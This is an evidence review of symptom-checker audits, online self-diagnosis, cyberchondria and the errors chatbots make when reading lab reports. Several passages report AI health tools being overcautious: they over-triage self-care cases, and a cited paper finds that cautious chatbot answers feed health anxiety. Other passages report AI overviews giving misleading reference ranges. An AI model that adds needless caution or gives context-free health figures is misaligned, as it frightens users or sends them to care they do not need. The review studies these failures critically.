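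The disagreement among the GPs is clearer evidence. The College's group thought that 32 of the 139 cases needed urgent care, while the other three GPs put the number at 45, 38 and 83. El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for benchmarking, because the "correct" answers change with the panel. They also note that vignette authors start with a disease and write a story to fit it, whereas GPs hear a story, consider several possible diseases and then investigate. They recommend studies with real patients, but those have the same problem, because clinicians still have to judge how urgently each patient needed care.

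Painter and colleagues suggest that auditors accept a range of answers. In their example, the reference answer for a patient with ear pain is to see a GP within three weeks, and the tool advises seeing a pharmacist within one week. An auditor who requires an exact match would mark this wrong, though the advice is probably safe and a reasonable use of health services.

Even with fixed answers, an audit's score depends on how the auditors calculate it. El-Osta and colleagues report that 28.6% of Healthily's advice was unsafe, but they got this figure by adding percentages of two different groups, 4.3% of the primary care cases and 24.3% of the urgent ones. By their counts, 48 of 556 simulations were under-triaged, or 8.6%.

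### Who types the case in

The six people in El-Osta and colleagues' study entered the same vignettes into the same tool and often got different advice. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For triage, kappa was 0.48 overall and lowest, at 0.29, for urgent cases, where mistakes would be most dangerous.

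Some of this variation comes from interpretation. Painter and colleagues point out that people differ in what they would call a fever or severe pain, and that they may enter symptoms in a different order. Because their vignettes left out details that a real patient would know, El-Osta and colleagues told everyone to assume that the patient did not smoke, was not pregnant, took no medicines and had no important medical history.

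In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Healthily staff, describe accuracy as a composite measure of the tool's performance and the tester's. Individual quirks in how people enter symptoms tend to average out in a large clinical study, but they directly affect the score in a vignette audit with one tester.

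Symptom checkers probably score higher when the person entering the information has medical training. In most of the studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed, clinicians entered it. Clinicians know the terminology and may correctly fill in details that the vignette omits. Schmieding and colleagues therefore warn that vignette studies may overestimate a tool's accuracy for the people who actually use it.

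### Cases that a tool cannot take

Only two of the 15 triage tools in the 2015 audit answered all 45 vignettes. Symptomate answered 14 and got nine right (64.3%), which put it fifth. But those 14 were relatively easy, and other tools tended to get them right too. In *How suitable are clinical vignettes for the evaluation of symptom checker apps?*, Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the 2015 audit and Hill and colleagues' 2020 audit with a score that allows for difficulty. Symptomate dropped from fifth to eleventh, and ten of the 15 tools changed rank, mostly in the middle.

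The same issue arises in Babylon's study, which reused the 2015 vignettes. The researchers tested only the 30 that described conditions within its scope, and the software put the right condition first in 21 of them, or 70%. If the other 15 counted as failures, the score would be 47%. The higher score is relevant to someone who knows that the tool covers their problem, but few people with a rash know in advance that the software cannot assess it, so the lower score is closer to what the public would experience.

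Kopka and colleagues also applied test theory, the statistics that exam designers use to find bad questions. In a good exam, candidates who get a particular question right tend to do well on the rest. Kopka and colleagues could check this for 41 of the vignettes from 2015. For 12 of those, the tools that triaged the case correctly did worse on the other cases. None of the 15 emergency vignettes reached the usual minimum for a useful exam question.

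The explanation may be that triage is more than one skill. A very cautious tool, for example, does well on emergencies and badly on self-care cases. When the researchers compared each vignette only with others at the same urgency level, just four of the 41 fell below the minimum. This is a good reason to report accuracy separately for each level, but a weaker reason to discard vignettes. The analysis covers only 15 or 16 tools per audit, and vignettes that looked useful in one audit did not reliably look useful in the other. Applying the rule strictly would also remove every emergency from the 2015 set. A heart attack that all the tools recognise doesn't help to rank them, but an auditor still needs to know if a tool's next version misses it.

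### The dispute over Babylon

In summer 2018, Babylon announced that its software had scored 81% on a sample of questions from the exam that British GPs take to qualify. It also said that the software's diagnostic ability was "on-par with human doctors", according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018). The main evidence for the second claim was a study by Razzaki and colleagues, in which GPs played patients from 100 scripts and consulted both the software and several of the study's seven doctors. On average, the doctors included the right condition in their lists of possible diagnoses 83.9% of the time, compared with 80.0% for Babylon.

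The company also said in Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that accuracy was 98% for the conditions seen most often in primary care. That matches the weighted figure from the same 100 vignettes, so it did not come from a separate test on common complaints.

Within days, Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, pointed out in *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018) that the study used artificial cases in a structured format and never tested the software with real patients. That November, Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) repeated the criticism in The Lancet, in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, and objected that doctors had entered the data instead of lay users. They found no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and thought it might do significantly worse. They asked for further clinical evaluation and for guidelines on how to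 test such systems rigorously.

Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied that the paper had called for larger real-world studies, one of which was under way, and had never claimed that the software outperformed doctors in natural settings. He also answered a complaint that some of the doctors were outliers. He said that Babylon performed similarly to two of the other doctors even without the weakest, who had found the right condition in only 64.1% of cases. This is true, but leaving that doctor out also raises the doctors' average to 87.3%, about seven points above Babylon.

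The study used only 100 vignettes, so Babylon's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The study therefore supports the modest claim that the software could match some GPs on scripted cases within its scope when another GP answered its questions. The critics were right that this is weak evidence of what would happen when a worried patient used the software alone.

### Audits by developers

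A developer's interest in the outcome of its own audit does not make the results wrong. For example, a team from Ada Health, which makes Ada, led Gilbert and colleagues' 2020 study of eight symptom checkers, with help from outside experts. No tool outperformed the GPs who assessed the same vignettes. Where the tools gave advice, Ada's was safe in 97.0% of cases, Babylon's in 95.1% and Symptomate's in 97.8%, all close to the GPs' average. Buoy's was safe in 80.0%.

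Ada's staff had a stake in the result, and the safety scores cover only the cases each tool answered. But a competitor scored slightly higher than Ada on safety in the study. Fraser and colleagues also note that Ada did well in the audit by Ceney and colleagues, who were independent of the company.

Developers can make their results easier to trust by publishing their test materials. Wallace and colleagues found that only two studies in their review had released their vignettes. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, which compared a new tool called Avey with five competitors, posted all its vignettes and screenshots of the sessions, so readers can check individual answers.

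### A test with emergency patients

Hamish Fraser, who co-wrote the Lancet letter with two others, later tested a symptom checker with real patients. He was also one of the outside experts on Ada's 2020 study. Over five days in September and October 2019, his team approached 50 adults at Rhode Island Hospital's emergency department, and 40 took part. The team excluded people who were critically ill or had injuries or mental health problems. The patients entered their own symptoms into Ada on a tablet before a physician assessed them, and neither they nor their physicians saw the results. Three other emergency physicians later read what the patients had entered, made their own diagnoses and then judged Ada's.

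| Matched at least one emergency department diagnosis (30 patients) | Ada | Three physicians, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First diagnosis | 30% | 47% |
| Any of the first three | 63% | 69% |

Ada was nearly as good as the physicians at including a correct diagnosis in its list but apparently worse at putting it first. With so few patients, only the best physician's lead over Ada in putting a correct diagnosis first was statistically significant. The physicians were also disadvantaged because they could not examine the patients or ask their own questions.

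The physicians assessed Ada's triage advice for 37 patients. They fully agreed with it in 62% of cases, considered it safe but too cautious in 24%, and considered it too risky in 14%. Advice counted as too risky if at least two of the three physicians thought it unsafe. The 14% would become 22% if one objection were enough, and 5% if all three had to agree. None of the five patients whose advice was rated too risky came to harm in the emergency department, but a study this small could easily miss rare but serious harm.

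The right diagnosis was also harder to establish with real patients. In a third of the 33 complete cases, the hospital recorded only a symptom, such as chest pain, as the final diagnosis. If Ada suggested a heart attack, the researchers counted that as correct if the hospital had tested for one, even when the test was negative. Because every patient had already gone to hospital, the study cannot show how Ada would advise someone deciding at home whether to go.

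A Canadian study that Fraser and colleagues cite found much the same pattern in real patients as the 2015 audit found in vignettes. Among 281 hospital patients, a symptom checker recognised all ten emergencies and 90% of the urgent cases, but only 29% of those who could have stayed at home. The researchers had to exclude half of their patients because they could not access the records of the visit.

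### What vignettes can and cannot do

Vignettes are most useful for rare, dangerous conditions. If 0.5% of home users have an emergency, researchers would need about 3,000 users to see as many emergencies as the 15 in the 2015 audit, and would then have to find out what happened to each user. Vignettes also give every tool the same information, so differences in scores don't simply reflect sicker patients. Researchers can also rerun them after each update, when a new clinical trial would be impractical.

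Vignettes cannot show how a frightened person describes chest pain, which questions that person misunderstands, or what they do with the advice. Painter and colleagues therefore expect a role for developers' own vignette tests, independent benchmarks and studies with real patients.

The paper lists 15 requirements for a common standard that would make vignette audits comparable. The standard should specify, for example, how many vignettes to use and how well they represent the intended users, which clinicians set the reference answers, and how many people enter each case. It should count over-triage as well as under-triage, and give credit for "safety netting", which means telling patients what changes should prompt them to seek help sooner. The paper leaves most of the numbers open. For instance, it calls for minimum scores for accuracy and safety but does not propose any.

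Painter and colleagues also support a recommendation from England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, for a national set of real patient histories that developers never see. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* notes that researchers have also used the 2015 vignettes, which are public, to test language models. Because these models learn from large amounts of online text, a chatbot may have been trained on both the cases and their answers.

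## Effects of online self-diagnosis on anxiety and care-seeking

Audits score the advice a tool gives, but they cannot show whether that advice frightens users or sends them to a doctor. Researchers have studied both effects since the late 2000s, first with search engines, then with symptom checkers, and most recently with chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and before-and-after comparisons, and only a few studies randomly assigned people to use a tool or go without it.

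### How searching might feed anxiety

People with cyberchondria keep searching for their symptoms online even as they become more distressed, whereas most people who look up a headache presumably find an ordinary explanation and stop. Journalists coined the word, which is not a formal diagnosis. Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research adopted it in *Cyberchondria* (2008) for the "unfounded escalation of concerns" about common symptoms.

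The proposed loop starts when someone is unsure whether a symptom, such as a headache, is serious and searches online. The results mention dehydration but also brain tumours, often without any indication of how much rarer tumours are. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* (Mueller, Jay and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 32 studies and found that people looked only at the top results and interacted more with those that mentioned serious conditions. Now more frightened, the person searches for tumours next, a step White and Horvitz called query escalation.

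Escalation seems to be uncommon in any single search. Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, report that about 2% of the queries in White and Horvitz's search logs were medical and that 5.3% of those escalated. Repetition was much more common, with 78.3% of the medical queries containing a symptom that the user looked up again within two weeks. But search logs don't record feelings, and people may repeat a search simply because the symptom persists.

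Schenkel and colleagues discuss two explanations of why anxious people keep searching. One is that each search makes them more anxious, which prompts another. The other is that searching sometimes brings relief, much as rechecking a locked door does, so they search again when the doubt returns. Schenkel and colleagues favour the second, in which occasional reassurance is enough to sustain the habit. If they are right, a calm answer can keep someone searching, just as an alarming one can. Researchers who only ask people how they feel straight after a search could then miss this continued searching.

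In *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety*, Apostol, Trifu and colleagues (2026) found that people who struggle with uncertainty had higher cyberchondria scores, partly because they also tend to dwell on their problems. Scores were lowest among those who said they had very good access to healthcare, possibly because people search less when they can get a doctor's answer quickly. But the study had only 96 participants, fewer than the 166 its power calculation required, and it surveyed each participant only once.

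### Does searching make people more anxious?

*Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis* (White and Horvitz, 2009) surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who looked up medical information online. When asked whether searching had ever made them more anxious about a condition they thought they had, 38.5% said yes, and 50.3% said it had ever made them less anxious. Respondents could say yes to both questions, so the figures do not show which effect was stronger or more frequent. Only about one in ten of the employees invited took part, and two-thirds of those were men.

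The people who became anxious most often blamed the mention of serious conditions (64%), alarming words such as "fatal" (41%) and the absence of harmless explanations (36%). Of the eighteen participants who considered themselves hypochondriacs, about two-thirds had become more anxious after searching, and only about a third had ever become less anxious.

Searching was more reassuring after a doctor had made a diagnosis, when 76% said it had helped reassure them. A patient with an unexplained flag on a lab report has no diagnosis yet, so the less favourable figures are probably the better guide.

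In a later Australian study of 400 emergency department patients, 39.9% became anxious or worried while searching (Paller, Haugen and Großschädl, 2026, *eHealth literacy in emergency care*). This is similar to the figure in the Microsoft survey. Neither survey shows how anxious these people would have been if they had not searched. People often search because they are already worried, and their symptoms may get worse while they search. Mueller and colleagues concluded that searching appears to affect anxiety, but that the studies lacked suitable comparison groups and did not follow people over time.

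Schenkel and colleagues pooled 12 samples totaling 4,653 people and found a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety (excessive worry about having or getting a serious illness). This means the two scores share roughly 40% of their variation (0.63 squared). An earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.62.

This relationship is strong, but it does not show that searching causes health anxiety. Anxious people may search more, or a third trait, such as difficulty with uncertainty, may lead to both. The questionnaires also overlap, so some of the overall correlation probably comes from measuring anxiety twice. The standard cyberchondria scale includes questions about distress while searching, and these had the strongest correlation with health anxiety, at 0.66, compared with 0.46 for questions about searching that interrupts other activities.

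Researchers can test whether online searching causes anxiety by helping people search less and seeing whether their anxiety falls. Schenkel and colleagues describe a trial by Newby and McElroy, who added exercises for cutting back on searches to an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Cyberchondria fell more in the treated group than in a comparison group, and this reduction statistically accounted for part of the improvement in health anxiety. However, the course also treated health anxiety in other ways, so patients may have searched less because they already felt less anxious.

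Two other studies measured the immediate effect of a search. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 American adults to read a short case and imagine it happening to a close relative. They then searched the internet for an average of about 12 minutes. Their anxiety averaged 3.3 out of 5 both before and after the search, though an imaginary illness probably causes less worry than a real one.

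In the other study, Martin and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 300 emergency department patients to no search, an ordinary Google search, or Google with its health features turned off. Those features directed users to physician-approved information. Paller and colleagues report that anxiety was lower with ordinary Google or no search than with the restricted version. Levine and Mehrotra cite the study as evidence that searching did not increase anxiety. The two accounts are compatible if ordinary Google left patients about as anxious as not searching and only the restricted version made them more anxious. What people find may therefore matter more than whether they search.

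An unchanged average can also hide opposite effects in different people. *Position* (2025), a paper about overcautious health advice from chatbots, cites 2016 research in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt more relieved. It also cites a 2024 study by Wetzel and colleagues in which over half of symptom checker app users scored above a cutoff for clinically relevant health anxiety. If that is typical, experiments on the general public may underestimate the risk to people who use these tools.

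### Worry about test results

Nearly all patients say they want their results immediately, but those results can still frighten them. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that radiologists have for decades cited patients' anxiety about medical terms as a reason to delay or withhold reports. Patients on online forums also blame their distress on jargon they can't understand.

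Ilkkilic and Evcen (2025), in *Cyberchondria and Health Anxiety in Patients Visiting Hematology Outpatient Clinic*, questioned 400 patients with abnormal blood counts at a clinic in Turkey between January and June 2025. None had a history of cancer, and all used the internet for health information. Higher scores in the table mean more anxiety or more severe cyberchondria.

| Abnormal result | Patients | Average health anxiety (0–54) | Average cyberchondria (12–60) |
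| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haemoglobin | 273 | 15.5 | 27.6 |
| White blood cells | 73 | 16.7 | 31.8 |
| Platelets | 54 | 18.4 | 30.1 |

Ilkkilic and Evcen suggest that patients associate white cell and platelet problems with leukaemia, which people in Turkey know as "blood cancer". Haemoglobin problems such as anaemia are more common and may seem less threatening. This is plausible, but they did not ask patients what they feared or had read.

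The correlation between cyberchondria and health anxiety was 0.41, weaker than in the meta-analyses. The study had no comparison group with normal blood counts and measured anxiety only once, so it cannot show whether the abnormal result or the searching made patients anxious, or whether they were already anxious.

If jargon were the main cause of worry, a plain-language explanation should reduce it. Alarifi and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 803 online workers to read either an original brain MRI report or a version simplified by a large language model. The prompt was "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" The team chose it with help from ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking and Gemini, which both ranked it as the most common request of its kind. Participants then took a quiz on the report and answered three questions about worry and distress.

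| Average score | Original report | Simplified report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding (out of 7) | 5.61 | 5.78 |
| Anxiety (higher is worse) | 3.23 | 3.24 |

Understanding improved by a statistically significant but small amount, equivalent to one extra correct answer for every six readers. Scores had little room to rise, because people who read the original already got 80% of the quiz right. More than 80% of the participants had a university degree, so patients with less education might gain more from a simpler version.

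Anxiety was practically the same in both groups. However, every participant was paid 25 cents to read the same report about a stranger. Patients reading about their own brain have more to fear and would be more relieved to learn that a finding was harmless, so the trial is only weak evidence about how a simplified report would affect their anxiety.

Participants who understood the report better were slightly more anxious, with a correlation of 0.18. This does not fit the idea that patients worry mainly because the wording confuses them. Careful readers may have scored higher on the quiz and also taken the findings more seriously. Plain language can make it clearer that a finding is worrying without telling the patient how likely it is to cause harm or what will happen next.

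### Chatbots and health anxiety

Researchers have not yet established whether chatbots cause cyberchondria, according to an October commentary by Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*. *Alexithymia and Cyberchondria*, a May review of research on cyberchondria in people who have trouble identifying their emotions, included no studies that examined chatbots directly.

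Chatbots may well harm some users. Aadam and colleagues point out that they respond quickly, sound authoritative and make it easy to ask another question. A worried person can get an answer to each new doubt at any hour, without having to open and compare several pages as with a search engine. Pu and colleagues found that chatbots' answers to the same question vary. A patient who asks again for reassurance may therefore get a new diagnosis to worry about.

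Chatbots could also calm people better than search results do. They can put the most likely explanation first and say that a serious one is improbable, which would address two of the complaints in White and Horvitz's survey. Judith Miller, the patient in Milwaukee, said she was not anxious after Claude explained her results. But if occasional relief sustains cyberchondria, reassuring answers might encourage a more anxious patient to keep asking.

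*Position* raises a different concern, that overcautious answers may frighten people. In its example of a user worried about complications from a medical procedure, two AI search tools, Google AI Overview and Perplexity, both gave answers that the paper judged could unnecessarily fuel health anxiety. It based this judgement on the text of the answers and did not measure how users felt.

A convincing study would randomly assign people to a chatbot, a search engine or neither, and follow them for several weeks. It would need to record their anxiety and how often they asked again, and report results separately for people who already had high health anxiety.

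### What people plan to do after using a symptom checker

Although symptom checkers often recommend more care than people need, the largest study of users' plans found that fewer people intended to see a doctor after using one. Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans*, analysed 158,083 sessions with Buoy, a free American symptom checker, between March and December 2018. At the start and end of each session, users reported what kind of care they intended to seek.

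The share of users who were unsure what to do fell from 34% to 21%. Among the roughly 91,000 sessions in which the user named a plan both times, the plan became less urgent in 32%, stayed the same in 65% and became more urgent in 4%.

The way Buoy asked the question may explain part of the drop. Buoy offered self-treatment and "watch and wait" as options only at the end of the session, so someone who had always intended to stay at home may have chosen primary care at the start. If they then chose to watch and wait, the researchers would have counted this as a less urgent plan, even though the person had not changed their mind.

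The data cover only the 12% of Buoy sessions that users completed and in which they answered both questions. Anyone who closed the website halfway through and went straight to hospital would be missing. The study also had no comparison group, so some users might have settled on a plan simply by thinking about their symptoms for a few minutes.

A smaller study in south London found less change. Miller, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*, invited patients in a GP's waiting room to try Ada before their appointment. Of the 494 who answered a question about Ada's effect on their decisions, 86.0% said it made no difference, and 12.8% said they would have chosen less intensive care, such as looking after themselves, visiting a pharmacy or delaying the appointment by a few days.

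Even these answers may overstate the effect on visits. About 92% of adults in the study said they would still have come to the clinic if they had used Ada beforehand. Among those aged 18 to 24, 22% said Ada had changed a decision, yet 96% said they would still have come.

All of these patients had already come to the clinic to see a doctor, so the study could not include anyone Ada might have persuaded to stay at home or to seek help. Three of the four authors worked for Ada Health, and an employee of the company approached patients in the waiting room. Some patients may have given more favourable answers as a result.

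### Whether the new plan is better

Planning less urgent care is an improvement for someone with a cold but dangerous for someone with a blood clot in the lungs. Winn and colleagues had no information about users' actual conditions, so they could not tell whether Buoy's users changed their plans for the better. In the 2020 audit led by Ada Health, about a fifth of Buoy's advice was unsafe, so some of the users who switched to less urgent care may have been wrong to switch.

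Levine and Mehrotra could tell whether participants' answers got better or worse after an online search because the researchers knew the right answer to each case. They wrote 48 vignettes, 12 at each of four levels of urgency. Each participant read one, named up to three possible diagnoses and chose a level of care, then searched online and answered again.

For the main results, Levine and Mehrotra counted triage as correct if the participant recognised whether the patient needed care within a day. They combined emergencies with same-day cases because the physicians who checked the vignettes sometimes disagreed on which were which.

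| | Before searching | After searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Correct triage | 74.5% | 74.1% |

After searching, participants were slightly better at diagnosis but no better at triage. Of the 640 people (12.8%) who changed their triage decision, 311 went from a wrong answer to the right one and 329 did the reverse. Counting only how many people changed their minds, as the Buoy study did, would have suggested that searching influenced decisions without showing that the good and bad changes nearly cancelled out.

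Before searching, participants correctly triaged 87.0% of the emergencies but only 69.3% of the self-care cases. Searching did not significantly change accuracy at any level of urgency.

These results apply to search engines in April 2019, which left people to decide for themselves what level of care they needed. A symptom checker or chatbot can recommend a level of care directly. An Oxford trial has tested whether chatbots help people make this choice, but the models have probably changed since, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

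### Whether people follow the advice

People may not follow the plans they record at the end of an online session. In *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, Meyer, Giardina and colleagues (2020) asked people what they had done after using Isabel, a symptom checker that mainly lists possible diagnoses. The March 2018 survey had 329 usable responses from registered American users. Isabel had advised 26 of them to go to an emergency department, and 14 went.

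With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The researchers also relied on people's memories and did not check medical records. The survey does not show how many of the 12 who stayed away needed emergency care. Symptom checkers often over-triage, so some of them may have made a sensible decision. Even so, studies that estimate a tool's effect by assuming everyone follows its advice are likely to be wrong.

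About 70% of Isabel users visited a doctor after using the tool, but just under half of those discussed its findings with the doctor. Some of those who didn't feared that the doctor would disapprove or think they were trying to second-guess the diagnosis. A clinician can correct a tool's mistake more easily if the patient mentions the tool's findings.

People may also give online information less weight than these studies imply. Paller and colleagues reviewed nine studies of emergency department patients and found that internet use was common, but most patients did not use it to decide whether to go to the emergency department. In White and Horvitz's survey, 122 of the 515 employees said that something they read online had at least once in their lives led them to book an appointment they would not otherwise have made. Some of those appointments may have been worthwhile.

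People who search heavily for health information online may also use more healthcare. Apostol and colleagues cite research in which people with more severe cyberchondria visited doctors and emergency departments more often, even after the researchers controlled for health anxiety. The extra visits would be costly for health services if they were unnecessary, but the figures do not show how many were.

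### Chatbots and medical care

People often turn to a chatbot when they could reasonably decide either way about seeing a doctor. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, published in August 2026, participants described using AI at night, when seeing a doctor was inconvenient, and for symptoms that worried them but did not clearly need immediate care. Advice probably has more influence on people with such symptoms than on people who obviously need care, such as those with a broken leg.

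A survey from Saudi Arabia suggests that chatbots can both delay and prompt care-seeking. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 403 adults who had used AI for health information, in two rounds between March and August 2026. Of these, 22.3% said they had postponed a visit because the AI reassured them, and 25.3% said they had sought care because it advised them to. Most respondents used ChatGPT, but the survey did not separate results by model version.

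Respondents reported what they had done, not just what they intended to do, but their answers rely on memory. The researchers recruited through social media, and 18.4% of respondents worked in healthcare, so the sample does not represent the Saudi public. The survey also did not assess whether people were right to postpone or seek care. The 22.3% would include both someone who put off a visit for a mild headache and someone who ignored an early sign of a stroke.

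Other surveys of AI users report changes in planned visits and requests for tests or referrals, according to *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an October 2026 study of Reddit posts. These surveys have the same weakness, because people who say a chatbot changed their plans might have changed them anyway.

A randomized experiment in China avoids this problem, though it examines visits that patients had already booked. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some hospital outpatients free access to a chatbot before their appointments. The experiment lasted a month and covered more than 10,000 visits. Among patients seeing the same doctors, those offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (baseline 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test (baseline 23%).

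Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on actual users was probably much larger. If the offer made no difference to patients who didn't use the chatbot, using it lowered the chance of a prescription by about 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by about 16. These estimates apply to the kind of patients who chose to use it, who tended to be younger and were more often first-time visitors.

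The changes matched the chatbot's advice. It added a caution 87.6% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 90.8% of the time when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time when it mentioned them. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of legal liability, since a harmful drug recommendation is riskier for a company than an unnecessary test. That may be part of the reason, but doctors also warn against taking antibiotics without a clear need.

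Access to the chatbot did not noticeably change whether patients kept their appointments. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the same hospital within two weeks, but this difference was only marginally significant and does not show that they were healthier. Chen and colleagues also could not tell how many of the missing prescriptions would have been useful, or how many of the extra tests were necessary.

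In a smaller survey within the experiment, patients with chatbot access were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow their doctors' advice, though several of these estimates were imprecise. Doctors also noticed lower compliance, but said patients who had used the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly.

The effect on prescriptions faded in the following months, but testing remained 1.6 points higher among patients who had been offered the chatbot. More tests give patients more results to interpret, including some that are flagged but harmless.

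## How a chatbot reads a lab report and where errors enter

To turn a lab report into useful advice, a reader has to copy the values and units, match each value to the right reference range, judge how far it departs from that range, see which values belong together, add facts about the patient, and decide what to do. A chatbot usually presents all of this as one fluent answer, so the patient cannot see which step went wrong. For example, if the chatbot misreads a decimal point, the rest of its answer may be a sensible explanation of the wrong value.

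### Copying the values

Text pasted from a patient portal usually keeps the numbers intact, but a chatbot has to read a photo or screenshot before it can interpret the results. *MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this step with 1,925 images of Chinese medical reports, including phone photos, screenshots and electronic documents. For each test on a lab report, the model had to return the name, value, unit and reference range, and determine whether the result was abnormal. The team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, tested only models that anyone can download, so the results do not cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The table shows how two of the stronger models performed with the image alone and then with text extracted by separate character-recognition software.

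| Share returned correctly | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, image only | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with text | Llama 4 Maverick, image only | Llama 4 Maverick, with text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test name | 90% | 96% | 89% | 97% |
| Value | 76% | 85% | 72% | 87% |
| Unit | 79% | 88% | 79% | 90% |
| Reference range | 82% | 89% | 78% | 91% |
| Abnormal or not | 60% | 84% | 76% | 87% |

Working from the image alone, both models found about nine in ten tests but returned the right value for only about three-quarters. The misses include wrong values as well as tests that a model left out or named differently. The researchers inspected the failures and found misread digits and units in small print, values attached to the wrong row or column, and missed flags where the mark stood apart from its value. A value in the wrong row may be the hardest mistake for a patient to notice, because the number appears somewhere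 on the report.

Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, got better results with phone photos of 60 printed ultrasound reports from India. Three small models copied between 93% and 95% of the numbers exactly. Even 95% is not very good for a long report, because if each number had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, only 36% of reports with 20 numbers would have no errors (0.95^20). In practice, errors probably cluster on the worst photos, so more reports would have no errors and a few would have many. The leading commercial models may well copy more accurately, but neither study tested them.

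Pasted text can lose the columns that show which range belongs to which value. *Checkup2Action* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with GPT-5.1 on routine health check-up reports. With plain text alone, the model's share of physician-listed issues found was 8 percentage points lower than when it also had the layout and page images, and its accuracy on how soon to follow them up was 4 points lower. Keeping the table structure and flags in the text recovered half of the first loss and most of the second.

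### Finding the right reference range

A reference range applies only to a particular unit, laboratory method and group of people. A vitamin D result of 25 is usually adequate if the unit is nanograms per millilitre, which is common in America, but points to a deficiency if the unit is nanomoles per litre, which British labs use. Both results are believable, so the number alone would not reveal a mix-up. Ranges also differ by age. A healthy, growing teenager can have a level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme from bone and liver, well above the adult limit.

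If the patient leaves out the reference range, a chatbot may supply one. *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 could give a basic interpretation even when the question included no ranges. But the range a chatbot supplies may differ from the one the patient's lab uses, or be out of date. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* (Niu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier studies, describes a version of ChatGPT whose training data lacked the current American reference value for lead in children's blood, 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. The previous value was 5, so a chatbot relying on it could have reassured the parents of a child with a level of 4.

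In January 2026, The Guardian reported on liver test ranges in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), the newspaper found that the summaries gave "masses of numbers, little context" and did not account for the reader's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. The fear was that someone with serious liver disease would see their value inside the listed range and skip follow-up care. Google removed the summaries for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests.

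At first, the removal missed some reworded queries. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that searching for "lft reference range" still brought up a summary, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Storyboard18 reported that hours later the reworded queries no longer brought up summaries, but Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

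Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites. That can be true and the criticism still hold, because a range that is correct for the lab that published it may not apply to the person reading it. Better ranges would not have removed the risk entirely, since some people with serious liver disease have normal liver enzymes. The investigation documented misleading answers but could not show how many people acted on them.

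In November, Hebditch's charity, now called Liver UK, joined Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others in asking the British government to set safety standards for AI-generated health information (Liver UK, 2026). One of its complaints is that AI answers can present information from other countries that is wrong for people in the UK. For a lab result, that could mean the wrong unit or range.

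### What a single flag is worth

Even with the right range, a flag is weak evidence of disease. The range leaves out 5% of healthy people by design. If 20 tests were independent, a healthy person's chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Tests on a real panel are not independent. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, both depend on how many red cells the blood contains, so they tend to fall outside their ranges together. If the 20 tests came as ten pairs that always agreed, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Healthy people would still average one flag each, because 20 × 5% = 1, but the flags would be concentrated in fewer people. Two linked flags, such as Judith Miller's carbon dioxide and anion gap, are therefore not two separate pieces of evidence.

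The chance that a flagged patient has the disease also depends on how common the disease is among people like them. Suppose 1% of these people have it. The test flags 90% of those who do (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Among 10,000 people, the results would be as follows.
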